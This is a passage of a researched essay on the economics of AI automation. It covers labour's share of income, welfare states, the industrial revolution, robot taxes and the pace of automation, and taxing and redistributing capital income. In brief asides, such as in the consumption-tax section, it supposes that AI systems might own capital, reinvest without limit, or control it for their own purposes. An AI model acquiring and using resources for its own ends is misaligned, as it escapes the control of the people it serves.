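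Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, and argues only that it will stay substantial. He thinks the argument works best for rich countries, and is more worried about poorer ones that sell them commodities. The argument also faces a difficulty if a small number of people own most of the machines, because relational workers need customers with money and each rich owner can use only so much of their work.

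### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the change will be slow enough for existing institutions to handle. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, compares AI to electricity and rejects treating it as "akin to a separate species". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they say they expect profound effects, but only after a long series of steps, only some of which a better model speeds up. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn how to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change.

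They point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, and that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after they became available.

Both examples are less reassuring than they seem. Air traffic control has no competitors, but a slow-moving insurance company may lose its customers to a new one built around AI. One product change removed the barrier to using the thinking models. Their use jumped as soon as OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically.

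Narayanan now expects quite radical changes to work. In an abstract for a May 2026 seminar at Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he said that the automation of most cognitive labour was "worth taking seriously", though he expected the effects to take decades. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that somebody can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to do next, because they would be wary of handing unknown risks to machines. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the normal-technology framework holds unless a sudden break occurs, for instance because AI starts improving itself, and that he was not very worried about that possibility.

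If he is right about the pace, governments will have time to see problems coming and respond. But a slow transition could still end in full automation, so the pace alone can't settle whether the economic system will eventually have to change.

### Welfare states and people without wages

The institutional argument does not depend on wages holding up. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, separates the direct effects of AI, such as cheating in schools, from its effects on how income is distributed. The direct effects are hard to predict, and each may need its own solution. But Bruenig thinks governments already know how to deal with unequal incomes, and that "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches will work perfectly fine".

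About half of all Americans do not have a job. They are children, students, pensioners, disabled people, carers and the unemployed, and they already live on some mixture of public benefits, savings and other people's wages. A state that can pay someone a pension from 67 to 90 would not need a new economic theory to start paying it at 50.

Automation might even make welfare spending easier to expand. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that ageing populations and the fear of discouraging work limit this spending today. If machines produced far more and the economy needed less human work, both constraints would loosen.

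*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, from the same magazine, recommends starting with unemployment insurance. Every US state already has it, and it pays workers from any industry, which matters because forecasts of who will lose out are often wrong. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Governments that had created a special subsidy for radiologists would have wasted their money.

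One reader objected that unemployment insurance is designed for people between jobs. It usually lasts about half a year, requires people to keep applying for work, and excludes graduates who have never had a job. Removing all of those restrictions would turn it into a universal basic income. This is a good objection to relying on unemployment insurance under full automation, but it does little to weaken Bruenig's broader point, since a basic income is also a cash benefit paid out of taxes.

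The fact that half the population doesn't work offers limited reassurance, because most children live on their parents' wages and most state pensions depend on taxes that current workers pay. Existing welfare states redistribute a great deal, but much of the money comes from wages. Under full automation, governments would need to raise that money from the owners of capital instead, and support nearly everyone at once. Markets and private ownership could survive this, but distribution would change much more than the word "boring" suggests.

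It might also be unpopular. Bruenig cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent favoured direct income support. On the right, City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* warns that an AI-funded welfare state could trap people in the kind of dependency that critics blamed on American welfare before the 1990s reforms.

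### What the models take for granted

Both the optimists and their opponents assume that much of today's world will survive. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) criticizes economists for changing a few parameters in their models while leaving the structure alone. These models usually take property rights as given, although a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it has value only if the state is willing and able to enforce it. They also assume that people's preferences are their own, but much more capable AI systems might shape those preferences as easily as parents shape a five-year-old's.

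The distinction between capital and labour may also break down. Investors can own and copy AI systems, as they can other capital, but these systems can learn and make decisions, as workers do. Comparative advantage then protects people less, because a company that needs more work done can start another copy of an AI system. A person's work might be worth thousands of times less than the minimum wage, and the person could become unemployable because work worth so little wouldn't justify the trouble of dealing with a slow human.

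Albrecht's model shows why these assumptions matter. In the model, accumulation eventually stops, partly because the savers are human households that would rather spend their money once returns fall too low. AI systems that owned capital and reinvested everything might never stop accumulating.

Kulveit illustrates the problem with a forecast that depends on ten assumptions. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten will hold only 0.6 per cent of the time. The calculation is harsh because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any one of them could reverse the result. It also counts equally against pessimistic forecasts. Kulveit names Trammell's work as an example of what he criticises. His argument is a reason to distrust confident predictions that existing institutions will cope, but it isn't evidence that they will fail.

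### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the most familiar example of an economy adapting to machines. Workers eventually became much richer while private ownership and markets remained in place, though how long this took is disputed.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen found that real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) grew by only 12 per cent from 1780 to 1840, while each worker's output grew by 46 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 to over 40 per cent, partly at the expense of landowners.

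Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce, which raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested much of those profits. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages began to keep up with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. He calculates that output per worker grew by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted using Allen's own cost-of-living index, grew by 18 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate wage growth of 35 per cent and Clark 46.5 per cent, which would mean there was no pause, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage figures more convincing than the ones they use.

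Crafts also disputes that labour's share fell. Allen estimates that it fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60.2 per cent. They disagree largely because they adjust wages for inflation differently. The prices of British exports such as cotton cloth fell fast, but the cost of living didn't fall as much. Workers could therefore receive a steady share of the value of national output while their wages bought little more than before. The same could happen with AI if it makes software almost free while rents keep rising.

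In Crafts's account, productivity grew too slowly to make anyone rich quickly. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770, while population growth roughly tripled. He concludes that economists who want a historical example of rapid automation reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere".

Averages also hide what happened to particular groups. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) describes how mechanisation displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers within a few decades. They lost their livelihoods and had no modern welfare state to help them. Weston points out in *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition* that social insurance, labour law and public education came largely in response to the upheaval. Rich countries already have those institutions, which gives them an advantage over Britain in 1800.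 But even on Allen's account, wages recovered because the new factories and railways still needed workers, and full automation would remove that need.

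## The case for slowing or steering automation

If mechanisation had taken twice as long, many of Britain's handloom weavers could have kept working until they retired, and fewer young people would have entered a dying trade. People who want to pace AI reason the same way. They want society to slow the adoption of machines that replace people, or to steer inventors towards tools that help workers such as nurses rather than robots that replace them.

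### When the less productive technology is better

Suppose a country must choose between two technologies. The first replaces workers and produces 120, of which 70 goes to owners and 50 to workers. The second assists workers and produces 110, of which 45 goes to owners and 65 to workers. If the government could move money at no cost, it should choose the first and transfer 20 from owners to workers, which would leave both groups better off than under the second. But taxes discourage some useful activity, and benefits cost money to run. To leave both groups at least as well off as under the second technology, the government can take at most 25 from owners and must deliver at least 15 to workers. If less than 60 per cent of what owners give up reaches workers, the country should choose the second technology, even though it produces less.

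Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, develop this comparison into a general theory, and find that steering is worth more the less efficient a country's safety net is. In an earlier version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) derive the right tax on a technology for a government that cannot make transfers at all:

τ = −Σ (∂w/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓ)

The sum runs over the inputs to production, such as labour and machines. ∂w/∂A is how much the technology changes what one unit of an input earns, ℓ is how much of that input each person owns, and u′ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person. If workers own no machines and are poorer than the people who own them, the covariance is positive for labour and negative for machines. A technology that lowers wages and raises profits should therefore be taxed, and one that does the opposite should be subsidised.

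Korinek and Stiglitz's 2025 version applies the theory to robots that do exactly the same work as people. No employer will pay a person more than a robot costs, so if a robot costs $18 an hour, wages can't rise above $18. A robot tax of $2 an hour raises that ceiling to $20, and the government can give the revenue to workers. But the country then produces less, because firms use fewer robots.

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below 1, as it probably is today, better machines raise wages by making labour relatively scarcer. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore find that a government trying to raise wages should favour inventions that improve machines over ones that improve workers' own productivity.

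The theory also implies that steering is useful only for a time. As technology makes labour less valuable, workers become poorer and steering at first helps them more. Once wages are too low for any choice of technology to raise them much, the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

### How much delay the models recommend

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study what happens to workers between losing one kind of job and finding another. Machines start doing some jobs at a cost that falls every year, wages in those jobs fall with it, and workers can leave only slowly. Using data on routine jobs in the United States, they estimate that 2.7 per cent of the affected workers moved to other work each year. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after 25 years. Incomes in those jobs fell by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000, then recovered by 2025.

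By one estimate, the government should have taxed automation technology at 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, then phased the tax out. This would have eliminated the affected workers' losses, estimated at 1 to 3 per cent of welfare.

Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing technological progress in the cases they study, even without a tax on automation. A small tax mainly stops firms from buying machines that were barely worth buying, so the country loses little output, while everyone still in the affected jobs earns more. Slower progress, by contrast, makes every machine worse. Costinot and Werning (2019) likewise conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when governments have only limited tax tools.

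*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers cannot borrow, a conclusion that does not depend on wanting a more equal society. A clerk who has just lost a job may expect to earn more in a few years but be unable to borrow against that income. Such a clerk would gladly give up $2 later for $1 now. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate. As a result, they take income from displaced workers in the years when those workers need it most.

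In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years if the government does nothing, but the best outcome comes from stretching this to 22 years. The tax that achieves this starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, and other workers lose 0.19 per cent. The overall gain to society is 0.20 per cent, or $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000. In their 2022 working paper, the overall gain was 4 per cent. To help displaced workers as much with wage supplements, the government would have to give them about $20,000 each on average.

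These modest numbers describe the automation of routine jobs over several decades, and AI may spread much faster. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions that eliminate the same number of jobs. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption, and the other takes 4.4. Training programmes have teachers and places for only so many people a year, so displaced workers wait longer in the faster transition, and some give up. The share who leave the labour force for good is 8 per cent in the slower transition and 26 per cent in the faster one. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others waiting to retrain a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, a cost that employers have no reason to consider.

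Levy Yeyati estimates that the faster transition is worth it if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent, or 3.4 per cent with much more retraining capacity. Anyone who expects AI to bring abundance expects much larger gains, so by this measure they should prefer the faster transition. But the measure gives no extra weight to displaced workers' losses, and the gains could go entirely to other people. Whether to slow down therefore depends again on whether governments would compensate the losers. Bond and Kremens (2023), whose model lets machines eventually take over every task, find that a tax-funded basic income deals with the consequences better than slowing automation.

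The case for a temporary robot tax also assumes that displaced workers can retire or find other work. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a government that taxes robots while the current generation of routine workers, who are too old to change skills, is still working. Those workers eventually retire, and the next generation trains for other jobs. Under full automation, there would be no other jobs to train for.

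### Technology that creates work

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, care more about the direction of technology than its pace. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable. Automation usually doesn't, and a tool that lets novices do what used to take years of training may not either. Even a tool that makes each worker more productive may not help. If accountants become twice as fast but their clients don't want more accounting, half the accountants could lose their jobs. Only technology that creates new tasks for skilled people is sure to be pro-worker.

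Their main example is aircraft maintenance. The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics, who earn a median wage of $79,000 and need long training to qualify. An airline could buy an AI system with cameras and sensors that gives instructions to "any kid with a screwdriver", and then stop paying for expertise. Or it could buy one that suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. The planes get repaired either way, but only the second system makes training more valuable.

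Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is better suited to assisting experts than to working alone. An unreliable assistant can still be useful because an expert can catch its mistakes, whereas a system that works alone has to be almost flawless. This advantage shrinks as AI improves, and AI has improved quickly.

They blame the shortage of pro-worker AI on firms that see more profit in replacing expertise, and on a belief among AI researchers that the highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Korinek and Stiglitz add that when workers have bargaining power, firms will choose less efficient technology if it makes those workers easier to replace. Taxes also encourage automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that taxing capital and labour optimally, instead of favouring capital as the US system did in the 2010s, would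 raise employment by 4 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points.

Correcting that bias doesn't require officials to decide which AI is good for workers. Some of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues suggest don't require this either, including stronger antitrust enforcement and a greater say for workers. Others, such as grants for worthwhile AI, do require that judgement, and economists disagree about how to make it. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he does not know what "pro-worker AI" means and, after reading the Acemoglu paper, is not sure anyone does.

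Satellite navigation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a technology helps workers. Korinek and Stiglitz gave it as an example of technology that helps labour, because it lets people who don't know a city work as drivers. But it also makes an experienced taxi driver's knowledge less valuable, so by Acemoglu and colleagues' standard it may not be pro-worker. A product that helps workers can also become a way to replace them. The mechanic's assistant learns from thousands of repairs by experienced technicians, and a company that wanted to replace those technicians would need the same data.

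### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by tying policy to unemployment instead of to kinds of technology. It sets out what the US government should do at three levels of disruption.

| Unemployment | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with rapid job turnover | Capital accounts for more people; wage insurance; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles; training tied to employers; better job matching |
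| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new entrants who can't find work; rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves towards the same payment for everyone; more public spending on work such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes and a basic income, which Anthropic does not yet endorse |

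Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites US evidence that it pays for itself, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Anthropic also warns that some early measures could do harm if the fall in demand for labour proved permanent, because they would tie income more closely to employment when people needed income that didn't depend on a job.

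Anthropic would back regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms if disruption at the second level exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, provided that the measures applied to every firm. It does not specify what the rules would be. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) had listed taxes on automation among ideas for a moderate scenario, without endorsing them.

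Anthropic's plan does not call for rules on the pace of automation until unemployment reaches 10 per cent. US unemployment is still far below that level, and millions of people would lose their jobs before it got there. Waiting that long conflicts with the research on gradual transitions. Lehr and Restrepo's tax is highest in the first decade, when incomes are falling, and Beraja and Zorzi's begins immediately.

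The unemployment rate can also miss people who have given up looking for work. If 10 of every 100 workers lost their jobs and all of them kept looking, unemployment would be 10 per cent. If a quarter of them stopped looking, it would be only 7.7 per cent, although the same number of people would be out of work. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it does not say what levels should trigger action.

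### Competition between firms and between countries

Anthropic wants uniform rules because a firm that slows down alone will lose business to firms that don't. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition can make firms automate even when doing so leaves them all worse off. In an industry of ten equal firms, suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $15,000, but the worker then spends $20,000 less on the industry's products. The firm bears only a tenth of that loss, $2,000, so it still gains by replacing the worker. If all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $15,000 but loses $20,000 in sales.

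In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms foresee the losses they impose on one another by automating, but they continue because each does better by automating whatever the others do. Basic income and taxes on profits don't change that incentive. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on other firms, fully corrects it. The basic model exaggerates the problem by assuming that owners spend none of their extra income in the industry, but the problem remains in a version that relaxes this assumption.

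A tax on each automated task would be hard to collect, since someone would have to establish which tasks a person would otherwise have done. Rules on layoffs are easier to enforce, but they restrict an insurer with 10,000 employees while leaving out a new rival that has no staff to lay off. The insurer's jobs would still disappear if its customers moved to the rival.

Uniform national rules do not bind other countries. If a country slowed automation enough to grow by 5 per cent a year instead of 10, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 10 per cent would be twice as large after fifteen years. Trammell and Patel worry that, with full automation, the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. The risk of falling behind is a strong objection to a long delay, but a weaker one to a temporary tax of 5 to 10 per cent, especially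 on work such as nursing or local delivery that is hard to do from abroad.

### Whether labour can stay essential

Some people argue that democracy depends on workers' economic power, which requires labour to remain essential. Trammell and Patel reply that steering technology to keep labour essential permanently would take an "ever more extreme" effort, which they consider hopeless. Korinek and Stiglitz's robot tax shows why. If robots cost $18 an hour, a tax of 11 per cent keeps wages at $20. If the cost falls to $1, the tax has to be 1,900 per cent, and the country pays twenty times what it needs to for everything that robots could make.

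Creating new tasks does not prevent this, because machines that can learn any job can learn the new tasks too. Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even in a model Acemoglu co-wrote, labour's share falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough.

Steering could still be justified for a decade or two. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek describes it as a way to gain time to build institutions that can support people when work no longer does. If governments did not build them in that time, workers would face the same loss of income later, when robots would be even cheaper.

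## Taxing and transferring: keeping private ownership and sharing the income

A government can leave data centres and robots in private hands, tax what they earn, and give everyone a share of the money. Unlike steering technology, this can work even if human labour loses its value. But it depends on the tax system, and most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, which automation increases.

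### What automation does to revenue

An imaginary country taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners, so the government collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in all. If output then doubles and labour's share falls to 20 per cent, workers earn 40, owners earn 160, and revenue is 36. The government collects 50 per cent more than before, but its revenue falls from 24 to 18 per cent of output.

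To also pay everyone an equal share of 20 per cent of output, the government would need another 40. Raising this from capital income would increase the tax rate on it by 25 percentage points, to 40 per cent, even if investors did not respond. Owners would still keep 96 after tax, compared with 34 before the change. Workers' after-tax wages would fall from 42 to 28, but the payments would more than make up for this as long as most people were not large owners. Both owners and workers could therefore end up with more. It is harder to know whether the government could collect 40 per cent of capital income, and what investors would do if it tried.

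Real tax systems have the same bias. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average tax rate in the European Union at 37 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent, yet government deficits grow by nearly 1 per cent of output. Most of the increase in deficits comes from lost tax revenue. Machines take over work worth about 4.5 per cent of national income, and governments lose 17.4 cents in tax on each euro that moves from workers to owners, so revenue falls by about 0.8 per cent of output. The Baumol effect adds a little more by making schools and hospitals relatively expensive.

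This result assumes that public services grow as fast as people want them to. If governments kept services at today's level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 per cent of output instead. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without making deficits worse, but people would want 11.3 per cent more as their incomes rose. European governments could therefore afford better hospitals than today's without raising tax rates, but those hospitals would not keep pace with the rest of the economy.

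Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, find a similar problem in the United States. In their most extreme scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. Federal debt, which would otherwise reach 175 per cent of GDP, ends up 49 percentage points lower. If the same households received the extra income as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49. This is because Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15 per cent of the extra capital income in tax, compared with 25.9 per cent of this group's income overall. Part of that gap comes from the rules on capital gains, under which owners pay nothing until they sell, and if they die first,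 no income tax is ever due on the gain up to that point.

Even the 49-point figure may be too optimistic, because it depends on the government sharing little of the growth. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, and 30 of those come from pensions, defence and other spending growing more slowly than the economy. A government that let pensioners and public services keep up with the economy would lose much of this gain.

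Higher taxes on wages could not fill the gap. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and about 5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Reaching the 18 per cent maximum would require a tax rate of 91 per cent.

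### Comparing the alternatives

Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to modern income taxes in the early twentieth century, expanded estate and wealth taxes mid-century, and value added taxes later. Governments made each change in response to a major shift in the economy, though sometimes late. The main taxes proposed for an AI-driven economy have different strengths.

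| Tax on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Grows as labour's share falls | Discourages saving, and investment can move abroad |
| Wealth | Reaches owners who report little income | Private companies are hard to value |
| Inheritance | Discourages saving less than other capital taxes | Raises money from each fortune only once a generation |
| Consumption | Does not penalise saving | Misses whatever owners reinvest |
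| Land and natural resources | Owners cannot move them or make less of them | Limited revenue |
| Compute and robots | Falls on the hardware likely to earn most | Discourages useful investment, and robots are hard to define |
| Tokens | Reaches AI companies' income early on | Likely to matter less as AI software becomes abundant |

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as wages shrink, because a consumption tax takes the same share of people's money whenever they spend it. Suppose someone has $100, can earn 10 per cent a year, and faces a tax that takes a fifth of all spending. If they spend the money now, they get $80 of goods. If they invest it for 30 years, it grows to $1,745 and buys $1,396 of goods, so the tax again takes a fifth. A 50 per cent tax on capital income would instead cut the return to 5 per cent and leave $432 after 30 years, three-quarters less than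 without the tax, while someone who spent the $100 at once would pay nothing.

A flat tax on consumption can still help the poor if the government pays out the revenue equally. At a rate of 20 per cent, someone who spends $20,000 a year pays $4,000 and someone who spends $1 million pays $200,000, but both receive the same payment. Most rich countries already have a system for collecting such a tax. Anthropic notes that 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have a value added tax. The exception is the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Korinek and Lockwood's rough estimate is that replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

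Consumption taxes apply to wealth only when somebody spends it. If a few owners reinvested nearly everything they earned, or AI systems controlled capital and used it for their own purposes, these taxes would miss most output. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax capital directly, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 per cent of AI-owned capital each year, the same rate at which people discount the future, however productive the capital is. If people care more about keeping consumption even over time, and capital earns 20 per cent a year, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent.

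The rate of a wealth tax would have to change with the return on capital. A 2 per cent tax takes 40 per cent of the income from assets that earn 5 per cent, but only 4 per cent of the income from assets that earn 50 per cent. Assets can also be hard to value, especially private AI companies. David Gamage, a tax expert whose proposals Anthropic describes, would combine a low tax on business wealth with the existing income tax. Companies can manipulate their reported profits and dispute their valuations, but doing both at once is harder.

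Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, especially inheritances. People seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had meant to spend but died before spending. Taxing large inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the living would. The government could also top up small inheritances, starting with a payment to every newborn.

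Land taxes have long been attractive because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other things that nobody can reproduce, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps some unique datasets, and to monopoly profits. But a land tax cannot take more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 per cent. Urban land would add to this, though much of its value comes from being near other people, which could matter less to business once machines do the work.

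### Taxes on robots, compute and tokens

Taxing AI directly would require deciding which technologies count, since washing machines and spreadsheets also replace human work. South Korea's policy is often called the first "robot tax", but it was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work suggesting that this change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, as well as scholars who doubt that anyone can define, administer or justify a robot tax.

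Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between what consumers buy and what businesses use. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription works like any other consumption tax. A tax on the tokens (small chunks of text) that a law firm's AI system processes makes the firm less efficient, because it may go back to slower methods to avoid the tax. They would therefore exempt business use as long as people do most of the consuming. They would normally keep taxes on chips and robots for the later stage, when consumption taxes miss most of the economy.

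Growiec and colleagues rank the same taxes by how much they reduce inequality, and get a different order. A token tax that pays for a basic income is effective at first, perhaps more so than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. Its effect then weakens as AI software's share of income shrinks, while a tax on physical capital, including chips and robots, remains effective. They also rank the capital tax above a consumption tax, which falls partly on people who own little.

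Growiec and colleagues' ranking leaves out most of what Korinek and Lockwood worry about, because it deliberately does not model how much people save or invest. A capital tax therefore looks better in their comparison than it would if they counted any slowdown in building new machines. Their case against token taxes also depends on software companies losing their share of income. If a few companies kept enough market power to charge high prices, a token tax could keep raising money for much longer.

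A fixed tax per token grows relative to the price as the price falls. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10 per cent to a price of $10. If competition pushes the price down to 10 cents, the same charge is ten times the price, and the government has to keep cutting it or drive customers away.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by the same three economists, gives another possible reason to tax AI. It finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile when AI lowers office workers' pay so far that they start to consider manual jobs, which the economists think could happen soon.

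### Whether workers end up paying capital taxes

Albrecht argues that taxes on capital would hurt the workers they are supposed to help. Suppose savers will finance new machines only if they earn 3 per cent a year after tax. If the government takes half of the income from machines, the machines have to earn 6 per cent before tax. Firms install fewer machines, until those they still use earn 6 per cent. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages.

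The tax can reduce wages by more than it raises in revenue. In an economy where the elasticity of substitution is 1, capital starts with a third of income and machines never wear out, the 50 per cent tax would eventually shrink the capital stock by 65 per cent and wages by 29 per cent. For every 100 of original output, workers would lose about 20 in wages, while the government would collect only about 12 to return to them. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to swap capital for labour, the more the tax shrinks the capital stock. A worldwide tax would not solve the problem, because savers who cannot move their money can still spend it instead of investing it.

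The effect is much smaller for machines that wear out quickly. In Albrecht's example of AI equipment that loses 30 per cent of its value each year, the required return is 33 per cent even without a tax. If owners can deduct that loss of value, a 50 per cent tax raises the required return only to 36 per cent, and wages fall by about 4 per cent. The tax also raises much less money, and workers still end up slightly worse off.

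All these figures assume that savers insist on a fixed return, however long it takes to get it. If very rich people save for power or status, or because they have run out of things to buy, they may keep saving at a lower return and pay more of the tax themselves.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital does economic harm, and they expect it to do more under full automation than today because growth would then depend directly on how much people save. They would tax it anyway, because people who no longer earn wages would not lose wages as a result. If capital earned 20 per cent a year and owners reinvested all of it, a 25 per cent tax on the return would slow growth from 20 to 15 per cent. People who owned nothing would receive an income that grew by 15 per cent a year, instead of no income.

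Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Albrecht is writing about the decades in which most people still live on wages, and Trammell and Patel about what comes afterwards. A consumption tax would avoid some of the conflict, and both sides acknowledge it as an option. Trammell and Patel object to relying on it because rich people might put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate, and because even a tax that worked perfectly would leave the machines, and the power that comes with them, with the same few people.

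### Capital that can leave

Any country that taxes capital more heavily than its neighbours risks losing investment. Trammell and Patel expect this problem to get worse under full automation, for three reasons.

First, investors could move their money faster. Most factories stay where they are, but their owners can invest the profits elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor then puts all the profits into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. The shift is faster still when capital loses value quickly. AI chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year are worth less than half their original price after two years, so a country where investors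 stop replacing them soon has little left to tax.

Second, investors today need workers, often skilled ones, which ties them to places where those workers live. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere. Third, new technology might let companies put productive equipment in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

Cooperation between governments is the obvious remedy, and it has worked on a small scale. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel point out that tax havens are easy to threaten because their small populations keep their economies small. A haven with many robots might soon have a large economy despite its small population, which would make it harder to threaten.

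The main international agreement sets a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Dozens of countries have applied it since 2024. If a group pays less than 15 per cent in one country, others can collect the difference through top-up charges. The United States did not join. In January 2026, the countries negotiating through the OECD agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main top-up charges because the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries may still apply the minimum to profits that American groups earn within their borders.

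The agreement shows that countries can limit tax competition, but its 15 per cent minimum rate is far below the 40 per cent in the example at the start of this section, and it covers only large companies' profits, not personal fortunes. The rules also exempt some profit for companies with physical assets, eventually an amount equal to 5 per cent of the assets' value. That would exempt all the profit of a factory that earned 5 per cent a year, but only a twentieth of the profit of one that earned 100 per cent, so the minimum tax would apply to a larger share of profit as returns rose.

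Governments could also tax companies where their customers are. Gamage proposes dividing a multinational's worldwide profit between countries according to its sales. A company could move a data centre from France to the Gulf, but its French customers would still be in France. Value added taxes also depend on where customers are, which is another reason to expect them to last longer than taxes on company profits.

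### Cash, services or insurance

The simplest transfer is an equal payment to everyone. If a government taxes all income at a flat rate and returns the money equally, the Gini coefficient falls by the same percentage as the tax rate. A 40 per cent tax would lower Trammell and Patel's illustrative Gini of 0.95 to 0.57, and a tax of about 56 per cent would lower it to 0.42, the current American figure for income before redistribution.

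The payment also has to grow. If it starts at 20 per cent of output and stays fixed while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be worth less than 8 per cent of output after a decade. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying it to total capital income for this reason. They expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

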